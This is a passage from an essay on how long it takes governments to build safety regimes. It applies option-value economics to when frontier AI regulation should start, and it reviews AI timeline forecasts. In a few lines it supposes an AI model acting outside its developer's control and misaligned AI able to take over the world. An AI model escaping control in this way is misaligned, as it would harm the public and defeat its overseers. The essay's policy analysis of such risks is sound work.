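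The quickest standard, an update to OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, took 15 months. It is a poor model for setting standards quickly because a court later struck it down completely. The next quickest took 18 months.

Experts and officials blamed the delays mainly on procedures added since 1980, changing priorities and unusually strict court review. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, usually with the employer's permission, and getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year. As in other cases, existing knowledge saves the mine safety regulator time, because its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and already know what happens there.

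OSHA is slower than most US regulators. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and two to five times as long as some other agencies. The 7.8 years is therefore towards the slow end for an established agency, even without counting the earliest work on each rule.

### Asbestos and the Late Lessons studies

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency report on 14 hazards, describes the longest lags. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a hundred years later. By then about 3,000 people a year were dying from asbestos in Britain.

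People noticed the delay in acting on asbestos while it was happening. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* quotes Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that chances to prevent the disease "were badly missed". The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims. The United States banned the remaining uses of asbestos only in March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

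However, the effectiveness date can differ from the date of a ban. Americans had been removing asbestos from schools and hospitals since the 1970s, so exposure was probably falling decades before the ban. The hundred-year figure therefore overstates the lag as defined here, though the response was still slow.

The agency also chose its cases because they went badly. All 14 were hazards that governments had wrongly treated as harmless, and many of the experts who wrote about them had taken part in the events. The agency also looked for false alarms, and in its second volume, in 2013, it confirmed only four of 88 alleged ones. But a list with no false alarms would still overstate the usual lag if it left out the hazards that governments handled promptly.

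The studies are more useful for explaining delays than for averaging them. In the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency blames short political and financial horizons, powerful companies with something to lose, and scientists who demand very strong evidence. It also points out that a technology has often changed by the time anyone confirms the harm, so people assume the current version is safe. That mistake would be easy to make with AI, since companies replace their models within months.

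In one of the agency's examples, the physician John Snow recommended on 7 September 1854 that the authorities remove the handle of a London water pump he thought was spreading cholera, and they removed it the next day. Snow had some evidence but no proof, and Robert Koch didn't announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. But removing the handle was cheap, the authorities didn't need to build anything, and they could have put it back if Snow was wrong. The outbreak was already declining, so the action probably helped less than people often think.

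### Airport screening after September 2001

The United States came close to building a large safety agency in a single year. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers. On 19 November Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal screeners in 429 airports.

Officials first thought they would need 30,000 screeners and ended up with about 60,000. Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003) reports that the government had never hired so many people so quickly except for war. GAO (2002) found that the Transportation Security Administration had hired only 2,475 passenger screeners by 13 July, four months before the deadline. It still met the deadline with more than 40,000, over 90 percent of them hired in the last four months. Dillingham's *Aviation Security* (2003) reports that the whole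 agency grew from 13 employees to about 65,000 in a year.

Equipment took longer to put in place. By the end of 2002 the agency was using explosives detectors on about 90 percent of checked bags, but some airports needed up to another year. Manufacturers had to make the machines, and airports had to find room for them.

The speed was expensive. *Aviation Security Costs, Transportation Security Administration* (Mead, 2003) reports costs of more than $5.8 billion in fiscal year 2002, whereas airlines had estimated their own security costs at about $1 billion a year. The agency had few people to supervise its contractors, and the cost of one contract rose from $104 million to about $700 million. Auditors examined almost $620 million of spending on screening companies and questioned $124 million of it.

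It's much less clear that the new screeners were good at finding weapons. Their predecessors had often missed them, partly because annual staff turnover exceeded 100 percent at most large airports. Ervin (2004), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, compared federal screeners with private ones at five airports and concluded from limited secret tests that both performed "equally poorly". The private screeners had been through the same federal hiring and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about private screening in general. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) also warned that the results couldn't be generalised to other airports.

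*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that in later secret tests, screeners missed 95 percent of weapons and explosives in 2015 and roughly 80 percent in 2017. These figures come from leaks about classified reports. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described another classified audit that had found serious weaknesses, which the agency had still not formally answered after almost five months.

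Screeners can deter attackers even if they miss many test weapons, and the agency confiscated more than 4.8 million prohibited items in its early period. Still, it may never have been able to reliably stop someone with a weapon. Building a staffed agency took one year, but it would be a mistake to use that figure as the time needed to build a working regime.

An AI regulator would also find it harder to hire as quickly as the TSA did. The TSA could train people with no background in security, while most people who know how to test frontier models already work for AI companies.

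### Missing and unfinished regimes

Averages of past build times can mislead even when every date is correct, because they leave out regimes that were never finished. Suppose ten governments each start building a regime. Six finish, after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 years, and four give up.

| | Six that finished | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average build time | 10 years | No finite average |
| Median build time | 9 years | 16 years |
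| Share finished within 10 years | 67% | 40% |

The five historical cases are all successes and leave out projects like Burlington Northern's train control system, so an estimate based on them would overstate the chance of finishing in a given time. Similarly, a historian who studied only working regimes would tell a new government that it had a two-thirds chance of finishing in ten years, when the real chance was 40 percent.

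Even GAO's more complete list has a similar problem. It counts OSHA's ergonomics standard, meant to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work, as finished after 8.3 years, although Congress cancelled it.

The *Late Lessons* studies picked hazards that governments had neglected, so their lags are probably longer than typical, while the successful cases make build times look too short.

Unfinished regimes cause a different error. Suppose three regimes took 4, 6 and 8 years, and two more are unfinished after 10 and 12 years. Leaving out the unfinished ones gives an average of 6 years. Counting them as finished today gives 8, which is still too low. If both eventually take 20 years, the true average is 11.6. They should be recorded as "more than 10" and "more than 12". The median is 8 however long they take, since both have already passed 8 years.

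GAO left out several standards that were still being written in 2012, including rules on silica, beryllium and walking surfaces that OSHA had begun about 15, 12 and 9 years earlier. Adding these three at their ages in 2012 raises GAO's average from 93 months to about 96, and the real figure would be higher because the rules were still unfinished. In 2012, a witness complained to the Senate HELP Committee that experts had recommended stricter silica limits in 1974. OSHA issued the silica rule in 2016.

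AI needs the same treatment. Both AI builds have lasted about three years so far, and the figure of at least 6 years for the United States includes a forecast. Statisticians can include unfinished cases by using the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a build finishes, they calculate what share of the builds still being counted remains unfinished, and they multiply these shares together. An unfinished case counts until its last year of data, then drops out.

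| Years since the start | Builds being counted | Builds that finish | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 89% × 5/6 = 74% |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 74% × 3/5 = 44% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 44% × 2/3 = 30% |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 30% × 1/2 = 15% |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The count starts with nine builds. One finishes after 2 years, and the two unfinished AI builds leave the count after 3, so six remain. The method gives a 26 percent chance of finishing within 5 years and a 70 percent chance within 10. Leaving out the AI builds would change these estimates only slightly, to 29 and 71 percent.

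The missing failures matter much more, and this method can't correct for them. If one build had failed for every build that succeeded, the chance of finishing within ten years would be about 35 percent instead of 70. Nobody knows the real number of failures, so 70 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

### Ranges for lag and build time

The build times fall into two groups. An existing body that mostly applied known methods took 2 to 6 years in these cases, though OSHA's average of nearly 8 years to write a rule suggests that the upper end is somewhat higher. Builders who had to develop new methods or win the consent of many governments took 10 years for reactor design, 12 for train control and 24 for declared nuclear material. Boilers also belong in this second group if the research is counted.

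| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Build time with an existing body and known methods | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Build time with new methods or many governments | 10 years | 12 years | 25 years |

These ranges leave out the extremes. Recombinant DNA had a lag of only 3 years, but in that case, unusually, the scientists warned about their own work. Asbestos took up to a century, depending on what counts as effective control. The ranges also apply only to completed regimes.

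Frontier AI belongs mainly in the last row, because many of the abilities that worry people still lack reliable tests. Rules that need no new methods can come sooner, as California's did, but they don't give inspectors a way to tell whether a model is dangerous.

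## When waiting is worth more than building now

If a working regime for frontier AI takes ten years or more to build, that is a clear reason to start at once. But a regime costs money and may hold back useful products, and a government that starts later will know more about the danger, which may turn out to be smaller than people feared. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for factories and wild land, and have found that waiting is better in some situations and hurrying in others.

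### The option value of waiting

Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build. In a year its owner will learn whether the factory's future profits are worth $180 million or $40 million, which are equally likely. The average is $110 million, so building today gains $10 million on average. An owner who waits will build only if the profits are worth $180 million, gaining $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $40 million. Ignoring the year of lost profits, waiting is worth $30 million more than building today. This difference is the option value of waiting. It exists because the owner can build later but can't get the money back after building.

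McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982; journal version 1986) calculates how much waiting can be worth. It begins with a plan to cut a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal later, but it can't restore the park once the canal is built, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

To find the margin, they assume that the value of the finished project moves up and down at random and that the investor can pay a fixed cost, F, at any time. The investor should wait until the project's value reaches

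V* = F × ε / (ε − 1)

where ε is the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here r is the interest rate, α is the average yearly growth in the project's value, and σ measures how much that value swings in a year. In one of their examples, r is 2 percent, α is zero and σ² is 0.02, or swings of about 14 percent a year. Then ε is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the project's value today only equals its cost, the right to build it later is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

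McDonald and Siegel also found that the risk of an opportunity vanishing without warning has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the project has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming worthless, r in the formula rises from 2 to 12 percent and ε rises to 4. The investor should then build once the project is worth 1.33 times its cost. A safety regime is somewhat like this project, because it loses much of its value if the danger arrives first.

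### When the harm can't be undone either

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a similar value in leaving land wild. Fisher restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A government can clear a forest now or wait, and it will later learn how valuable the wild forest is.

Suppose the cleared land will be worth $10 million, while the wild forest will turn out to be worth either $20 million or $2 million, with equal chances. A government that must settle the matter today compares $10 million with an average of $11 million, and can expect $11 million at best. A government that keeps the forest until it knows will end up with $20 million or, by clearing, $10 million. That averages $15 million, so the option is worth $4 million. In general,

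option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the later values of clearing and keeping, and E means the average over everything the government might learn. The result can't be negative. Fisher proved that it is the same quantity as the investor's option value. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

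The theory therefore favours whichever choice can still be changed later. That choice is obvious for a forest but often unclear for a safety rule. Companies can't recover what they spend to comply with a rule, which is a reason to delay it. But a pollutant may be impossible to remove from the air, which is a reason to act early.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models both the sunk cost of a policy and the lasting damage from pollution. A pollutant builds up, nobody knows how much harm it will do, and the government can pay once to stop the emissions. In this model, more uncertainty always led to more delay, because acting commits society to the policy's whole cost, whereas waiting another month adds only a month of pollution.

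How long the pollution lasts still strongly affects when the government should act. In one of Pindyck's examples, 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, and the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons. If none disappears, the government should act at 6.7 million tons.

Two of Pindyck's assumptions make delay look less harmful than it would be for many dangers. He assumes that emissions stop as soon as the government acts, so there is no build time, and that damage grows gradually, so a short delay never does much harm. If a danger can arrive suddenly while the regime is still years from being ready, a short delay may do great harm.

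### How build time changes the answer

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985; journal version 1987) added build time to the investor's problem. In its example, a factory costs $6 million and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. The interest rate is 2 percent, the factory's value swings by 20 percent a year, and a finished factory earns 6 percent of its value each year. The table shows how much a finished factory must be worth today before the firm should start. The six-year figure for the simple test follows from the paper's numbers.

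| | Built instantly | Built over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test: benefits exceed costs | $6.0 million | $8.1 million |
| Allowing for option value | $8.6 million | $11.0 million |

The firm is more cautious when building takes time, mainly because it earns nothing during construction. The option value of waiting raises the threshold for building by roughly 40 percent in both columns.

The firm can also stop at any point after it starts, and what it has already spent shouldn't affect whether it continues. When only $1 million of work remains, it should continue as long as the finished factory would be worth more than about $1.8 million.

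In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found that a long build time can weaken the case for waiting. They studied a firm that can abandon a project if things go badly. Its losses are limited, but it may miss large profits if it starts too late, because it can't build quickly once conditions improve. Greater uncertainty makes those missed profits larger, so it can lead the firm to start sooner.

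Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, studied a firm resembling an electric utility, which has to meet demand it can't predict. When a power plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the utility wait longer. When a plant took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less and could make the utility start slightly earlier. A safety regulator seems more like a utility than a factory owner, because for both the regulator and the utility, running short is damaging and there is no quick way to catch up.

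*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) helps to reconcile these results. With a short build, uncertainty discourages investment as usual. With a long build, increasing uncertainty at first raises the profit level at which the firm invests, but beyond some point lowers it. The longer the build, the wider the range in which uncertainty encourages investment. So uncertainty is a weaker reason to delay when the build takes a long time.

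### When the unknown is a date

Most of these models concern a value that drifts up and down, but for a dangerous technology, much of the uncertainty is about when something happens. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda studied a company about to launch a product. Its profits will grow until some unknown date, perhaps when a rival product appears, and then shrink.

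In one numerical example, a company is deciding when to launch, and a downturn comes after two years on average. Raising the variance of the downturn date from 5 to 40, without changing the average, moved the best launch date up from 0.58 years to 0.20 years. The value of the opportunity first rose and then fell as the variance increased, whereas in the standard theory more uncertainty never lowers it. The company mainly fears a downturn just after it has paid for the launch, and spreading out the possible dates can make that less likely.

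This result doesn't carry over directly to safety, because a downturn hurts a company that has already invested, while a dangerous technology hurts a society that hasn't finished building its safety regime. But the method still applies. A government should ask how likely the danger is to arrive in the years when its decision makes a difference, rather than how uncertain the arrival date is overall.

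### Build now or in two years?

Suppose a regime costs C and takes L years to build. The danger is real with probability p. If it arrives before the regime is ready, the harm from being unready is D. The government can start building now, or wait w years, learn whether the danger is real, and build only if it is.

| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of building | C | p × C |
| Expected cost of being unready | p × D × chance of arrival before year L | p × D × chance of arrival before year L + w |

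Waiting saves (1 − p)C, because the government doesn't build a regime against a danger that isn't real. It costs p × q × D, where q is the chance that a real danger arrives between year L and year L + w. Waiting is therefore better if

(1 − p)C > p × q × D

Let p be 0.3, L be 4 years and w be 2 years, and suppose a real danger arrives at a constant rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−0.2t), which is 44.9 percent after four years and 30.1 percent after six. The difference, q, is 14.8 percent. Waiting saves 0.7C but adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.148 × D, or about 0.044D, so building now is better once D exceeds about 16C.

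Whether the government starts now or in two years matters only if the danger arrives in years four to six. Either way, the regime would be too late for a danger that arrives in year three and ready for one that arrives in year eight.

The next table shows an odd consequence of this for regimes that take a long time to build. It uses build times from earlier cases and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column covers a different kind of danger, which does harm every year from its arrival until the regime is ready.

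| Build time | Chance a real danger arrives first, even if work starts now | Build now if a single disaster would cost more than | Build now if each year of harm would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% | 11C | 2.6C |
| 4 years | 55% | 16C | 1.9C |
| 6 years | 70% | 23C | 1.6C |
| 12 years | 91% | 78C | 1.3C |
| 25 years | 99% | 1,050C | 1.2C |

When the risk is a single disaster, a very long build time weakens the case for starting. If an institution takes 25 years to build, a real danger would almost certainly arrive before it was finished, so starting two years earlier would rarely help. A government in that position needs something it can build faster.

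If the harm is continuing, a longer build time strengthens the case for building now. The technology will probably already be doing damage by the time the regime is ready, so a two-year delay means nearly two more years of damage. Boilers and CFCs did continuing harm, and their regimes were worth having even though they were late. AI could do both continuing and one-time harm, since criminals can use hacking tools every year, while losing control of a very capable model might happen only once.

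The example's assumption that two years will reveal the truth favors waiting. If the government has only a 50 percent chance of learning that a harmless technology is harmless, and builds unless it learns this, the 16C falls to about 8C. New evidence can also mislead, as falling estimates of ozone loss did shortly before the discovery of the Antarctic hole.

### How often are warnings wrong?

The damage above which building now is better depends heavily on p. It would be about 61C if p were 0.1 instead of 0.3, and about 7C if p were 0.5.

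The European Environment Agency examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four. The rest included real hazards and questions that scientists had not settled. One of the four was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The government stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis, so a false alarm can also do lasting harm.

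The agency's cases don't show that about 95 percent of warnings are right, because the agency started with cases that critics had called false alarms, and many warnings never become famous enough for anyone to criticise. If the government ignores a warning and no disaster follows, the case probably won't appear on any list. If that figure did hold for all warnings, building now would be better even if the damage were only a third of the cost of the regime.

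Governments have also usually demanded strong evidence before acting, which keeps false alarms rare. Acting on weaker evidence would lead to more of them. So the 88 cases are good evidence that past regulators didn't constantly overreact, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular new warning is right.

How quickly a government can reverse its response to a false alarm also matters. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, so if that alarm was mostly false, the guidelines did much less harm than a permanent ban would have.

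### The arguments for waiting on AI rules

A common worry is that early laws will aim at the wrong things. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the example of the safety rules the company wrote for its own future models. Amodei warns that with a fixed list of this kind, requirements that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can. Amodei also mentions an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well.

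This is a strong argument against writing detailed requirements into a statute. It is weaker against creating a body that can change its rules, as the steamboat inspectors and the members of the Montreal Protocol could. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that the usual reasons for delaying a business project can become reasons to start sooner if the project is reversible enough, and the same probably applies to rules. However, a body that can change a rule may not do so, as the Protocol's outdated exemption for chemical feedstocks shows.

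The EU AI Act provides evidence both for waiting and for building now. Its first draft was poorly suited to frontier AI, but because a bill was already under way, legislators could quickly add rules for general-purpose models.

Another argument is that rules protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, as California did. Waiting may also help large companies, because it gives them time to grow rich and influential enough to resist later rules. Amodei's company plans to spend heavily to promote its legislative proposal, so readers have some reason to check whom the details would favour.

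The most harmful mistake might be to lose AI's benefits. Delaying a good medicine by a year can lead to many deaths, and C should include these losses along with the regulator's budget. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. For medicines and other products that AI helps to create, he worries more about slow regulators than about missed dangers.

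But the size of this loss depends on the rule. Four years of the UK AI Security Institute's budget total £264 million. In the example above, that would be worth spending now to prepare for a disaster costing more than about £4 billion. A test that delays each frontier model by 30 days deprives society of that model's benefits for a month, and a ban on training larger models could deprive it of vastly more. Someone can reasonably support building the institute now and still want much better evidence before supporting a ban.

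Other people doubt that the danger is near. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. On this view, society will have time to adapt, and drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence may do more harm than good.

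Someone who finds this persuasive might put p at 0.1 and the arrival rate at 0.02 a year. Building now would then be better than waiting only if the damage exceeded about 250C, rather than 16C. Most of the disagreement about timing therefore comes from different estimates of the danger, and option theory can't settle which estimate is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that businesses adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption does little to delay hazards that need only one capable user or one model acting outside its developer's control. A hacker, for example, doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise their work. The hacking incidents of 2026 make it hard to argue that every serious danger is decades away.

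### Anthropic's choice of transparency first

Anthropic made a decision of this kind. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to the company that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself. But nobody knew exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with the aim of collecting evidence first and writing better-targeted rules later. Amodei says that such measures "preserve optionality", which is close to how an economist would describe them.

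Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence now existed, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Mythos. The essay calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Amodei also worries that policymakers' early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

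Starting with transparency laws may not have been a mistake, and Amodei doesn't describe it as one. A detailed testing law from 2024 might have required the wrong tests. But transparency laws probably contributed little to the evidence that changed people's minds. California's had been in force for only about three months when Anthropic announced Mythos. People learned about the danger because the models became more capable, which would have happened without these laws.

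The harm caused by waiting may not show for years. If a binding regime takes four years to build, one started in 2024 would have been ready in 2028, and one started in 2026 will be ready in 2030. The delay causes whatever extra harm AI does between 2028 and 2030 because the regime isn't ready, so nobody can yet say whether waiting was the right choice.

The estimate of "at least a year" is one executive's judgement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the rules are written. Still, even after choosing to wait for evidence, the company now thinks policy is late.

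Amodei also applies similar reasoning to the next stage. He accepts that governments may need tougher measures if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like aircraft, but he advises against getting ahead of today's dangers. That advice could fail if the tougher measures take longer to build. International inspections of declared nuclear material took 24 years to build, and a government that waited for a clear sign before starting on something similar for AI would probably finish far too late. Amodei does recommend laying foundations for a faster response, but how much they would help depends largely on how much of the work they include.

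### Small steps that buy knowledge

Unlike the information discussed so far, some information arrives only if someone spends money to get it. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a pharmaceutical company, which can't find out whether a drug works until it runs trials. They show that when only spending can reveal a project's value, more uncertainty can increase investment.

Similarly, Pindyck (1992) argues in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* that a builder who doesn't know how much time and effort a construction project needs finds out only by working on it. The same applies to L. Watching companies release models doesn't show a government how long it takes to develop a reliable test for dangerous AI abilities.

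The early stages of a project can be worth paying for even if the whole project isn't. Majd and Pindyck describe an earlier model, by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, in which each stage reduces the uncertainty about the project's value. A firm may be right to start a project that looks like a loss on average, because it can stop after the first stage if the results are bad.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares three choices for a company considering AI: adopt it fully, wait, or run a small pilot. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is an investor writing about businesses, but the comparison applies to regulators too.

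In the earlier example, suppose the government spends 0.1C now on test methods and a small expert staff. After two years it learns whether the danger is real. If it is, the government pays the full C but needs only two more years to finish, because it has already done the slowest work. The table shows the expected total cost of each plan, including the damage if the danger arrives before the government is ready.

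| | If a disaster would cost 10C | If a disaster would cost 30C |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 2.7C | 6.0C |
| Wait two years | 2.4C | 6.6C |
| Small step now, then decide | 2.1C | 5.4C |

The small step is the cheapest plan in both columns. The regime is ready after four years, as it would be if the government built everything now, but the government doesn't pay for the rest if the danger isn't real. When a disaster would cost 10C, the step would be worth taking even if it cost 0.4C.

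These savings depend on choosing a step that would otherwise hold up the rest. For frontier AI, the best candidates are test methods and people who can run the tests. Publishing safety plans is easy, but it shortens the build only if someone uses the plans to develop better tests.

Someone also has to build the rest if the danger proves real. Burlington Northern never did that with its automatic train control.

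## The chance that a safeguard is ready before advanced AI

How early to start depends heavily on T, the time until dangerous AI arrives. The examples so far assume an arrival rate of 0.2 a year. In late 2026, well-informed people expected highly capable AI to arrive anywhere from 2027 to the 2060s, and a safety regime's chance of being finished in time varies greatly over that range.

### The METR assessment

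Many of the shortest forecasts rely on one investigation. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

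METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On the company's main index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the index gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

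Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material included METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure.

People who accept the doubling still disagree about what it means. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. Training power had not grown unusually fast, so for overall progress to double, methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes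 both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments did not speed up, the work had to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. If this kind of acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

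In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts the tenfold figure. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should also give them more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times faster even without any help from AI. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model, which implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times faster.

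Tadepalli's objection seems strong against the tenfold figure, though OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do. The objection doesn't undermine the doubling, which METR measured from test scores. But if extra experiments caused much of the doubling, the acceleration is less likely to be self-reinforcing, because a company has to buy more chips to keep it going.

### Forecasts for 2027 and forecasts for 2050

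Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's work as the biggest single reason. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the automation of AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

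The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done best, because researchers can test whether an idea works.

One piece of evidence can shift such forecasts by years. Nikola Jurkovic of METR once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, around 2027. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he moved his median forecast to the end of 2029 in February 2026. In November, after the METR assessment, he brought it back to the end of 2027.

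The most distant dates come from a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round that closed in May, six months before the METR assessment. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, gives dates in between. He argues in *Broad timelines* (2026) that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, because so many well-informed people disagree.

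| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by Ord | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
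| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% chance of falling 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | Median 2047 |
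| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050; middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

The survey's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The AI Futures and Jurkovic forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had expected progress to be far slower than it was and AI experts somewhat slower, while company leaders had expected it to be only slightly faster. The survey's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos had nearly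 reached that level, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed.

Some evidence also supports the slower view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from test results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models could do in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's could. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research may not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because collecting the necessary data in other fields may be slow. METR's assessment has little bearing on that step.

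I would give the forecasts for the next few years substantial weight but not treat them as settled. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, and thinks a plan is bad if it works only when AI comes in 2027 or only when it comes later.

### A constant arrival rate

A regime is ready in time if L is shorter than T. If the yearly arrival rate r is constant and L is known exactly, as in the earlier choice between building now and waiting two years,

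chance of being ready = exp(−rL)

Here exp(−rL) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rL. If r is 0.2, the average wait is five years, and advanced AI has an 18 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already.

Each year of delay multiplies the chance of being ready by exp(−0.2), which is 0.82, and so cuts it by 18 percent. For a build that takes four years, the chances are:

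| Work starts | Regime is ready in | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 years | 45% |
| In 1 year | 5 years | 37% |
| In 2 years | 6 years | 30% |
| In 4 years | 8 years | 20% |

For a given forecast, r in the formula is 0.69 divided by the median number of years until arrival. A median of 12 years gives an r of about 0.058 and a 79 percent chance that the four-year build is finished before advanced AI arrives. A median of one year gives a 6 percent chance.

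### When both times are uncertain

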